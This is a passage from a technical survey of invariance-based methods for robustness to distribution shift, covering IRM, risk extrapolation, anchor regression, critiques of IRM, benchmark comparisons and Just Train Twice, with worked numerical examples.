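min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), such that w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

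In other words, it must be possible to train a classifier on the features separately in each environment and get the same classifier every time. If Φ keeps both X₁ and X₂ in Arjovsky and colleagues' example, the best weights on them differ between environments, so no single w satisfies the constraint. If Φ keeps only X₁, w = 1 is best in both. A Φ that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, but always predicting 0 has a total loss of 60 over the two environments, compared with 30 when Φ keeps only X₁.

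IRM and invariant causal prediction can give different answers. In the earlier example, where the noise in Y stayed at 10, the regression on both variables was the same in both environments and had an error of only 0.91, so IRM would keep X₂. IRM searches for the best invariant predictor, whether or not its inputs are causes of Y, so it will keep a correlation that no training environment disturbs.

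The constraint contains a separate training problem for each environment, which makes it impractical for a large network. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty that measures how far w is from satisfying the equations that define the best classifier in each environment. Penalizing the distance between w and the best classifier itself works badly, because that distance can grow as the features improve. Suppose the features are X₁ and c times X₂. As c shrinks towards zero, the features approach the right ones, but the best classifier at σ² = 10 has a weight of 0.91/c on the second feature, which cancels the shrinking. At c = 0.01 that weight is 91. The distance therefore keeps growing as c shrinks, then drops suddenly when c reaches exactly zero, whereas the penalty based on the equations changes smoothly with c.

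They also observe that Φ and w are partly redundant, because any rescaling of one can be undone in the other. It is therefore possible to fix w in advance, and for linear predictors a single number, 1, is enough. Φ then produces the prediction itself, and the practical version, IRMv1, solves

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ].

The gradient shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. For squared error, it equals −2 E_e[Φ(x)(y − Φ(x))], which is zero when the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions.

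ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the rule 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂. Its gradient is 0.59 at σ² = 10 and −0.59 at σ² = 20, so its predictions are 1.5% too large in the first environment and 0.8% too small in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data. Among linear rules, only the invariant rule and the rule that always predicts 0 have a gradient of zero in both environments.

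But a penalty only discourages reliance on X₂, and IRMv1 needs a very large λ to remove it. At λ = 1,000, the linear rule with the lowest sum of loss and weighted penalty is about 0.92 X₁ + 0.24 X₂. At λ = 100,000, the weight on X₂ is still 0.055. Adding X₂ with a small weight b to X₁ changes the gradient only in proportion to b², so the penalty grows as b⁴, while the loss falls in proportion to b. The program in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper counts the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the loss.

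The right λ is hard to know in advance, so Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) train it along with the model in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*. One set of parameters adjusts the features to lower the loss plus penalty, and a second set adjusts λ to raise the penalty. They report that this performs better than a fixed λ in most situations. They also list too little diversity in the training environments as a limitation, which no choice of λ can fix.

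Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all other environments if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that Φ keeps. With 100 inputs and 50 features, that means more than 52 environments. They regard this bound as pessimistic. In simulations with 20 inputs and three environments, IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants they tried.

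### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. They built it in three steps:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is 0 to 4 and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random, so that even perfect digit recognition is right only 75% of the time.
3. Choose the colour to match the flipped label, except in 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

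Colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The digit predicts it correctly 75% of the time in every environment, so colour is the better cue only in training. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs for the trained models.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
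| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |

A rule that followed colour alone would score about 85% in training and 10% in the test environment, so the ERM network was relying mainly on colour. Its extra 2.4 points in training probably come from memorising some images. IRM scored 16.6 points lower than ERM in training and 49.8 points higher in the test environment, without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. It still scored six points lower than the network trained without colour. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the IRM network was not perfectly invariant, especially where its outputs were most extreme. They suspect that those regions held too few images for the penalty to detect a difference between environments.

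The experiment is close to ideal for IRM because the dataset is large and only the correlation between colour and label changes between environments, by ten percentage points. Environments in real data would differ in many other ways.

### Why worst-case training keeps the colour

Invariance differs from worst-case training on these data. The colour rule has an error rate of 20% in its worst training environment, and the digit rule has 25%, so training for the worst environment keeps colour, even though the colours reverse in the test environment. Krueger and colleagues (2020) tried worst-case training on these data in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, and the model reached 22.3% accuracy in the test environment.

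Group DRO would reject colour if the groups were combinations of colour and label. The colour rule has an error rate of 100% in the two groups where colour and label conflict, while the digit rule has an error rate of 25% in all four groups.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a more general version of the argument. Suppose a model f minimises the largest value of R_e(f) − r_e over the training environments, where r_e is a fixed allowance for how hard environment e is. Then, under standard smoothness conditions, f is a stationary point of a weighted average Σ λ_e R_e(f) with non-negative weights λ_e, meaning that no small change to f would reduce this average to first order. To prove this, they rewrite the problem as minimising a number M subject to R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every e. At the solution, the gradients of the R_e, weighted by λ_e, sum to zero.

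In the linear example, every weighted average of the two environments acts like a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ is between 0.91 and 0.95. Without allowances, worst-case training minimizes error in the noisier environment and gives X₂ a weight of 0.95, slightly more than ERM's 0.94. An allowance equal to the variance of Y in each environment lowers the weight only to 0.91.

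The proposition doesn't support the general conclusion of Arjovsky and colleagues that robust training would never discover the invariance, although the conclusion is right for this example and for Colored MNIST. A weighted average can be enough if some mixture of the data breaks the correlation, as equal weights on the four groups of bird photographs do. Worst-case training fails on Colored MNIST because colour predicts the label correctly between 80% and 90% of the time in every mixture of the two environments, and the digit rule is better only when colour's accuracy falls below 75%. A stationary point also need not be a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues showed with a two-point example that, for non-convex losses, worst-case training can reach solutions that no weighted average would select.

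### Extrapolating from the training environments

Krueger and colleagues kept the worst-case objective but enlarged the set of distributions. If colour predicts the wrong label 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in another, further change in the same direction would raise that to 30% or 40%. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), trains the learner for such cases.

In ordinary mixtures, the weights on the environments are non-negative and add up to 1. The minimax version of REx lets them go down to a negative limit λ_min, so with m environments the objective is

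(1 − mλ_min) × max over e of R_e + λ_min × Σ_e R_e.

On Colored MNIST with λ_min = −0.5, the adversary can give the first environment a weight of 1.5 and the second −0.5. The colour rule's error is then 1.5 × 20% − 0.5 × 10% = 25%, equal to the digit rule's, and any lower λ_min makes the digit rule the better choice. At λ_min = −7, the adversary can reach the test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time. In general, a negative weight can produce negative probabilities, and then the extrapolated case does not correspond to any possible dataset.

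Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler and more stable. It minimises

Σ_e R_e + β × (variance of the R_e across environments),

which pushes the model towards equal loss everywhere. If the loss is the error rate, the colour rule has a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while the digit rule has a sum of 0.50 and no variance, so the digit rule wins once β exceeds 80. Equalising losses can mean raising the loss in the easier environment, which no form of worst-case training over the same environments would have a reason to do.

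Equal loss can also identify causes. For a linear causal model, Krueger and colleagues prove that a predictor must have the true causal weights if its squared error is the same under three different fixed settings of each variable. With any other weights, the settings that leave the error unchanged would have to solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions.

On Colored MNIST, the variance version of REx reached 68.7% in the test environment and the minimax version 66.1%, close to IRM's 66.9%. Some of these results came from settings tuned on the test environment, which a designer could not do in practice. On DomainBed, a benchmark suite, Krueger and colleagues instead chose settings using held-out data from the training environments. ERM, IRM and the variance version of REx scored within 1.4 points of one another on each of four datasets, and all three reached about 52% on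 the suite's version of Colored MNIST. Invariance training can thus make a network stop relying on colour, but its success on this benchmark depends a good deal on how the designer picks the settings.

IRM and REx have different weaknesses. REx treats a high loss the same way whether the model has failed to learn an environment or the environment is noisier. In Arjovsky and colleagues' linear example, the invariant rule has losses of 10 and 20, while ERM's rule has losses of 0.92 and 0.96. The second pair is lower and more equal, so the variance penalty favours X₂ at every β. IRM handles this case because it does not require equal losses.

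IRM does worse when the mix of inputs also changes between environments. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST with such changes, for example by making some digits much rarer in one environment than in the other. The variance version of REx beat IRM on all three. To check whether poor settings explained IRM's results, they tried 340 random combinations of settings for each degree of imbalance. Where the imbalance was strong, IRM never did better than chance. REx was also unreliable, doing better than chance in only 2% to 24% of its trials.

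### Settings between ordinary regression and invariance

Full invariance protects against changes of any size, and the linear example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) argue that real changes are seldom arbitrarily large, so the causal solution is often too conservative. Their method lets the designer choose how large a change to prepare for.

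An anchor is a variable A from outside the system that accounts for differences in the data, such as the hospital or the year. Write P_A for the part of a quantity that a linear regression on A can predict. If A only records the environment, P_A replaces each example's error with the average error in its environment. Anchor regression chooses the weights b that minimise

E[((y − xᵀb) − P_A(y − xᵀb))²] + γ E[(P_A(y − xᵀb))²].

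The first term measures errors within environments, and the second measures how much the average error differs between them. At γ = 1 the terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 the method ignores differences between environments. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches two-stage least squares, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

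Suppose there are two equally large environments. In both, X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1 plus an offset. The offset is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. Anchor regression then gives X₂ a weight of 10/(11 + γ) and X₁ a weight of 1 minus that. The table shows the mean squared error when the offset at deployment is 1, as in training, or larger.

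| | Weight on X₂ | Offset 1 | Offset 3 | Offset 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 0.83 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 70.4 |
| γ = 9 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 |
| γ → ∞ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The rule with γ = 9 has the lowest possible worst-case error for offsets up to 3. More generally, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for linear models, each γ minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to a certain strength, in the directions in which the anchor shifts the training data. A designer who wants robustness to a change of hospital should therefore use the hospital as the anchor. The guarantee about prediction holds even if the anchor affects Y directly, which two-stage least squares does not allow, but the weights then no longer have a causal meaning.

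The method only detects shifts in averages. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, every variable has mean zero in both environments and only the variances change, so the second term is zero for every rule and γ has no effect.

### When the label causes the input

With ordinary data, we can train a model for counterfactual invariance only indirectly, by enforcing a pattern that an invariant model would show. The right pattern depends on the causal structure of the data, and Veitch and colleagues warn that a method suited to one structure may not work on another.

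A bird's species determines its shape, so the label causes the input. The shape rule predicts "waterbird" for 86% of the photographs with water in the background and 14% of those with land, because waterbirds are more common over water. Requiring equal rates of "waterbird" predictions on both backgrounds would therefore heavily penalize the shape rule. Among waterbirds alone, the rule predicts "waterbird" 90% of the time on either background, so the right condition is that the prediction is independent of the spurious feature among examples with the same label.

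Now suppose the task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful. The text causes the label, and the spurious feature is a cheerful tone. Products with devoted fans attract both cheerful reviews and readers who vote generously. Half of the cheerful reviews and half of the gloomy ones are informative. Among cheerful reviews, readers vote for 90% of the informative ones and 70% of the uninformative ones. Among gloomy reviews, they vote for 50% of the informative ones and 10% of the uninformative ones.

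A predictor that relied only on how informative a review is would score cheerful and gloomy reviews alike overall, so the right condition here is that scores be independent of tone across all reviews. Requiring independence within each label, as with the birds, would be wrong. Among reviews that readers voted helpful, only 56% of the cheerful ones are informative, compared with 83% of the gloomy ones, because a gloomy review has to be better to win votes. Even the ideal predictor's scores would therefore differ by tone among those reviews.

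IRM requires the features to predict the label in the same way in every environment. Whether this requirement is suitable also depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. If half of the birds in one country are waterbirds, a bird that looks like a waterbird might be one 90% of the time. In a country where 80% are waterbirds, the figure would be 97%. Shape is then no longer an invariant feature, even though each kind of bird looks the same and is photographed the same way in both countries. Krueger and colleagues note that when the label causes the input, it is more sensible to assume that the distribution of inputs for each label is fixed and the proportions of the labels vary.

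The direction of causation between input and label is not always clear. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two students discuss whether recognising handwritten digits means inferring from the pixels what the writer had in mind, or imitating an annotator who looks at the pixels and then chooses a label. On the second view, the relation between image and label is nearly the same everywhere, and ERM has a good chance of success if it has enough varied data. The label for a chest X-ray, however, may come from a biopsy. In that case the disease caused both the image and the label, and the relation between them can differ between hospitals.

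A designer doesn't need to settle the question if they can produce counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the spurious feature. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs such as the same digit in red and in green, or a portrait and a copy in which an image generator has changed the person's gender. The pairs can amount to less than 3% of the training data. Each training step first adjusts the network to treat both members of a pair alike, then adjusts it for the task as usual. If the network still makes different predictions for too many pairs, the method shrinks the task adjustment relative to the pair adjustment.

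This method requires someone to name the spurious feature, as group labels do. But it needs only one environment and no conflicting examples. Surner and colleagues include a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background, so comparing environments could not help.

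## When invariance training fails to find the invariant feature

For invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to work as well on other data as it did on Colored MNIST, four things have to be true:

1. The training environments differ enough to expose every spurious feature.
2. A model that satisfies the penalty really is invariant across those environments.
3. What is invariant across the training environments stays invariant in use.
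4. The designer can choose the penalty's weight and the other settings without data from the environment of use.

### More spurious features than environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs under a simple model of the data. The label y is +1 or −1, and all features have normally distributed noise. The core features have mean yμ_c in every environment, while the spurious features have mean yμ_e in environment e. Outside some degenerate cases, the best linear solution to the IRM problem uses only the core features if and only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some combination of the spurious features looks invariant, and using it lowers the loss.

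Suppose each bird photograph has a score for its background and another for its watermark, both with a noise variance of 1. In one country, the background score averages 2 for waterbirds and −2 for landbirds, while the watermark score averages 1 and −1. In a second country, these averages are swapped between the two scores. The sum of the scores predicts the label in the same way in both countries, averaging 3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds, although neither score does so alone.

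The sum identifies 98.3% of the birds. If the shape score averages 1 and −1 with the same noise, shape alone identifies 84.1%. IRM therefore keeps both the shape and the sum, and reaches 99.0% accuracy in training. In a country where the first country's background and watermark scores change sign, IRM's accuracy is 6.8%. A third training country in which the background and watermark scores both averaged 2 and −2 would have exposed the problem, since the sum would then average 4 and −4.

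When 50 of 100 inputs are spurious, Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee requires more than 52 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' guarantee requires only 51, and they prove that 50 are too few. Colored MNIST has two environments and one spurious feature, so it meets Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition on the number of environments. Photographs from three hospitals probably do not, since the hospitals may differ in their scanners, patients, staff habits and much else.

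### Invariant near the training data only

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that shows a different problem. They draw balls around the average spurious features of each label in each training environment, making them large enough to hold nearly all the examples. The feature extractor passes on only the core features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier gives the spurious features the same weights that ERM would.

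This predictor is identical to the ideal invariant one on nearly all the training data, so its IRM penalty is tiny. With 100 spurious features and balls about 1.4 times as wide as the typical spread of the examples, the two differ on at most four training examples in a million. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it gets at least about 97.5% of examples wrong.

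The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to other invariance objectives, including risk extrapolation (REx). The same construction should work against any objective that evaluates a model only on training data, so the result is more about the data than about IRM's penalty.

They also argue that if the training environments covered all possible variation, ERM would do just as well. Colored MNIST is a counterexample for at least one meaning of "covered". Every combination of digit and colour appears in training, so no region lies outside the balls, yet ERM still fails when the correlation reverses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) cites an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the inputs from different environments overlap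 substantially.

### A penalty that checks one number per environment

IRM requires the average label at each value of a feature to be the same in every environment. IRMv1, its practical version, uses a penalty that, for squared error, requires only that a model's errors be uncorrelated with its predictions in each environment. Kamath and colleagues use a two-bit version of Colored MNIST to show how far a model can depart from IRM's requirement and still meet this weaker one.

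The label is +1 or −1, equally often. The digit points to the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment, and the colour points to the wrong label a fraction β of the time, with β equal to 0.20 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. A rule that treats the two labels symmetrically is fixed by two numbers. It predicts a when both cues point to +1, and b when the digit points to +1 but the colour to −1. The penalty is zero when

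(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

in each environment. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's gives 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. Four rules satisfy both equations:

- a = b = 0, which always predicts 0;
- a = b = 0.8, which uses only the digit;
- a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which uses both cues;
- a = 0.294 and b = 0.956, which also uses both.

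IRM itself allows only the first two rules and picks the digit rule. IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight λ picks the third rule, because it has the lowest training loss of the four. The table gives half the mean squared error.

| | β = 0.20 (training) | β = 0.25 (training) | β = 0.90 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

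The rule that IRMv1 selects is not invariant. Where the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. The rule also relies on colour more than ERM's rule does, and relies on it more as λ increases. Adding environments does not help if β is below 0.28 in all of them, because both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a rule that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at every value.

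The failure in this example affects the learner's confidence but not its accuracy. All three rules in the table follow the digit whenever the cues disagree, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. Repeating the algebra for other error rates shows that the two extra solutions exist only when the digit is wrong less than about 15% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, the digit is wrong 25% of the time, so that benchmark could not have revealed this problem, at least with squared error.

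Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits, using the counterexample's error rates. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the algebra predicts a worse result for IRMv1. The predicted gap was clearer when the network processed the digit and the colour separately, a setup closer to the two-bit problem.

Sampling noise can make a strict penalty reject even the invariant feature. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRMv1 with unlimited λ finds the digit rule, then changed the cues' error rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. IRMv1 then selected the rule that always predicts 0. So λ has to be large enough to remove the spurious feature but small enough to allow for differences caused by sampling noise.

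### Features that identify the environment

IRM compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one of them, so it cannot compare hospitals if a network's features take different values in each. The metal token in the chest X-rays could produce such a feature by identifying the hospital. If a feature only identifies the hospital, one classifier can be optimal everywhere by predicting each hospital's most common diagnosis.

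Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset to make invariance training miss the invariant feature. They flipped 25% of the labels on handwritten digits, as in Colored MNIST, but made label 1 account for 90% of the first training environment and 10% of the second. A fraction ρ of the images with label 1 are green in the first environment and blue in the second. In both environments, a fraction ρ of the images with label 0 are red. In the test environment, the labels are balanced and 80% of the images with label 1 are red. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

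| | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| IRM with feature matching | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

Their remedy, feature matching, adds a penalty when examples with the same label have differently distributed features in different environments, as they would if a feature identified the environment. It helps a good deal at the two lower values of ρ and not at all at the highest. Matching without the IRM penalty does about as badly as ERM.

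It follows logically that a network can escape the constraint in this way, but the experiment is weaker evidence that networks do so. The digit is not invariant in IRM's sense either, just as shape was not when two countries had different shares of waterbirds. If the flips affect both labels equally, a digit that points to label 1 is right 96% of the time in the first environment and 25% of the time in the second, so IRM's penalty favors dropping it.

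Guo and colleagues balanced the labels within each environment, but this did not improve IRM's accuracy. After balancing, whether an image is red has exactly the same relation to the label in both training environments, so IRM's penalty does not discourage using that cue, even though the relation reverses in the test. The failure seems to come more from too little variation between the training environments than from the model getting around the penalty.

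### Invariance that does not last

A designer who has found every truly invariant predictor can still choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues describe an example with two cues, each taking the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label given either cue alone is 0.3 times that cue, but the average label given both cues varies between environments. A predictor can therefore stay invariant by using either cue alone, but not by using both.

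In every environment, the first cue is 0 a third of the time, and it is uninformative when it is 0. If the second cue is 0 less often than that in the training environments, IRM selects the second cue. But in other environments the second cue may almost always be 0. The loss from using it then approaches 0.50, the loss from always predicting 0, while the loss from using the first cue stays at 0.47. The first cue is therefore the safer choice, although the difference in loss is small.

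Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance across the training environments extends to others. Suppose a numerical parameter describes each environment, and inputs and labels can take only finitely many values. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, so that their values over any small range determine their values everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. This result applies to invariance in IRM's full sense. For the weaker condition behind IRMv1, their proof requires a continuum of training environments.

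Ordinary continuity in how environments vary with a parameter is not enough to identify the invariant predictors. In one construction, the training environments fill a quarter of the parameter's range but still don't determine which predictors are invariant over the rest. A designer therefore has to believe that the process behind the training environments will also produce the later ones. This is plausible when the mix of patients changes gradually, but less so when a hospital replaces its scanners.

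### Choosing settings without the test environment

Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings on Colored MNIST partly by accuracy in the test environment, but picked ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues ran both methods 100 times with random settings, IRMv1 still usually had a much lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage was real. But the IRMv1 network that best met its objective on the training environments had a higher test loss than a rule that always predicts 0, so the training data did not identify the good settings.

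*DomainBed*, the benchmark suite on which Krueger and colleagues later found little difference between ERM, IRM and REx, makes the choice of settings part of the test. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz used it to compare ERM with eight specialised methods under the same conditions on seven datasets, including a version of Colored MNIST. They chose settings in three ways, which gave ERM these average accuracies in unseen environments:

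| Data used to choose the settings | ERM's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8% |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% |

On the dataset where the choice mattered most, ERM's accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 58.5%, a far larger gap than the differences between methods. The conference version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reports that no method in the suite beat ERM by more than one point. ERM also beat every result earlier papers had reported for these datasets, which suggests that some of the apparent gains from specialised methods had come from weak baselines.

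Later results are mostly similar. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan (2022) observes that most specialised methods beat ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST, and contrasts this with DomainBed's results on realistic ones. Koh and colleagues (2021) found no consistent advantage for IRM on WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts. Dranker and colleagues (2021) found that IRM helped little on natural language inference when the environments were genres of text, but did better when they built environments that differed in how often a known bias occurred.

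These benchmarks measure accuracy in a new environment, and a method can fail to improve it for several reasons. A dataset may contain no strong spurious correlation for IRM to remove, or the correlation may not vary between the training environments. Guo and colleagues suggest that the high-dimensional features in DomainBed's networks overlap too little between environments for IRM to constrain them. The benchmark averages cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

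### Conditions under which IRM is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reply to the theoretical criticism with conditions under which IRM has the lowest possible worst-case loss. They divide the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and consider every distribution in which the label depends on X₁ in one fixed way. Nothing has to be linear, and the noise need not be normal. Any exact solution of the IRM problem over continuous functions is then optimal if:

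- the features that are invariant across the training environments are also invariant across all the others;
- the training environments together cover every possible value of X₁;
- the feature extractor outputs more numbers than X₁ contains;
- for squared error, the probability density of the label given X₁ is continuous, or, for log loss, at least two labels are possible at every value of X₁.

Kamath and colleagues' example with two invariant cues is consistent with this theorem because the example allows only a narrow family of environments. Toyota and Fukumizu allow any change that preserves the link between X₁ and the label, and some of those changes would break the link between the second cue and the label.

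The designer can control the size of the feature extractor. The first condition is much harder to ensure, because it requires that the training environments be varied enough and that the invariance continue to hold. Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has yet found what would guarantee this condition in their setting. They also don't address whether IRMv1 or any other practical method solves the problem their theorem is about.

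Better optimisation could help with that last gap, but only if the objective is right. In the two-bit example, a perfect optimiser of IRMv1 with a large λ relies on colour more than ERM does, and the networks that optimised it imperfectly relied on colour less than the perfect optimiser would. The features the network has learned before the penalty is applied also matter. Guo and colleagues trained the network with ERM for 200 to 1,000 steps before switching on the penalty, to examine the idea that IRM works by removing spurious features from what ERM has already learned. If so, IRM needs a starting network that already represents the core feature.

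### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, started from such a network, the small pretrained language model DistilBERT. They kept its parameters fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representations of each text. The tasks were to judge whether readers found a book review helpful, to assign news articles to one of four topics, and to tell romance from thriller plots.

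They created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted words such as "moon" and "sun" that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, the inserted word depended on a hidden variable that also influenced the label. In the third, they selected texts so that an existing property, such as length or a star rating, usually predicted the label. The test environment reversed each shortcut. Each cell gives the test accuracy of ERM, then IRM, in percent, averaged over three runs.

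| | Book reviews | News topics | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM beat ERM in all nine cases, but lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data. The result for the hidden common cause is doubtful, because ERM had the higher test accuracy in all 12 comparisons for that shortcut in the paper's own search over penalty weights. Grunenwald and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also chose the penalty weight λ by accuracy on the reversed shortcuts, so the study does not show that a designer could have found it from training data. The choice of λ is less critical for the other two kinds of shortcut, where most of the values they tried beat ERM.

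The design makes IRM's other assumptions easy to meet. The two environments differ in essentially one shortcut, and label proportions are the same in both. A linear classifier on 768 fixed features cannot memorise tens of thousands of texts, so the penalty still affects training, unlike in a network that fits all its training data. When the experimenters made the two environments identical, IRM had no differences to use and did no better than ERM, but even a small difference helped.

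Two further tests used less artificial shortcuts. One used biographies from ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse. The person's gender matched the profession's majority gender in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. After the experimenters flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender a competitive cue, average test accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. IRM's average gain over ERM was 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 26.9 points for the five with the least similar. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM still reached only 47.1%, slightly below chance.

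The other test added actors' names to 5% of a set of film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly to positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly to negative ones. With λ at 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The penalty also overcorrected, so that adding Sandler's name to a positive review made the classifier 5.1 points more likely to get it right. With λ at 10, overall test accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's, 74.5% against 73.9%, but the classifier still relied heavily on the names.

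### Where the assumptions hold

IRM is best supported when the designer knows the likely shortcut, has environments where the shortcut's strength varies, and trains a simple model on features that already contain the core signal. The training environments can then expose the shortcut, and a low penalty is reasonable evidence that the model has stopped relying on it. Experiments on the training data cannot show whether the invariance will last, so the designer has to judge that from knowledge of the world. Even in these cases, the weakest point is choosing the penalty weight λ without test data.

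When environments occur naturally, as genres or hospitals do, the designer usually does not know how many spurious features there are or which of them vary. The benchmark results give little reason to expect IRM to beat a well-tuned ERM in such cases. This weakens IRM's main advantage, that nobody has to name the spurious feature. Someone who knows a shortcut well enough to build environments around it can often label the groups too, and train with group DRO. Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with group DRO, so it is unclear which would have done better on their texts.

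## Robustness when nobody has labelled the groups

A designer may have only photographs and their labels, without the group labels that group DRO needs or the separate environments that IRM needs. Most methods then start by training a model in the ordinary way, with ERM. If that model relies on the background, its mistakes will mostly be on photographs where the background is misleading, so the designer can use those mistakes in place of the missing group labels.

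### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this idea into a simple algorithm (JTT):

1. Train an identification model with ERM for only T passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
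4. Train the final model on this set with ERM.

Early stopping is necessary because a network that fits every training example has an empty error set. Liu and colleagues used 60 passes and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and one pass and λ = 50 on CelebA.

In the bird example, an identification model that follows the background misclassifies exactly the 50 conflicting photographs. With λ copies of each, the background rule makes 50λ errors on the new training set. The shape rule makes 5λ + 95, which is fewer once λ exceeds about 2.1. At λ = 19, all four groups have equal weight, as if someone had labelled and balanced them. Very large values of λ are harmful because, above 171, the most accurate rule on the new training set predicts the opposite of the background rule.

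If the identification model follows the shape, it misclassifies 100 photographs, 10% of every group. Copying those photographs lowers the shape rule's accuracy, to 50% at λ = 9, while the background rule stays 95% accurate at any λ. The background's advantage over the shape is therefore larger in the new training set than in the original.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. Liu and colleagues took the group DRO figures for the first three datasets from Sagawa and colleagues.

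| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

The error sets were more mixed than in the bird example. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data. But the published proportions imply that slightly more than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because only 23% of the training photographs show waterbirds.

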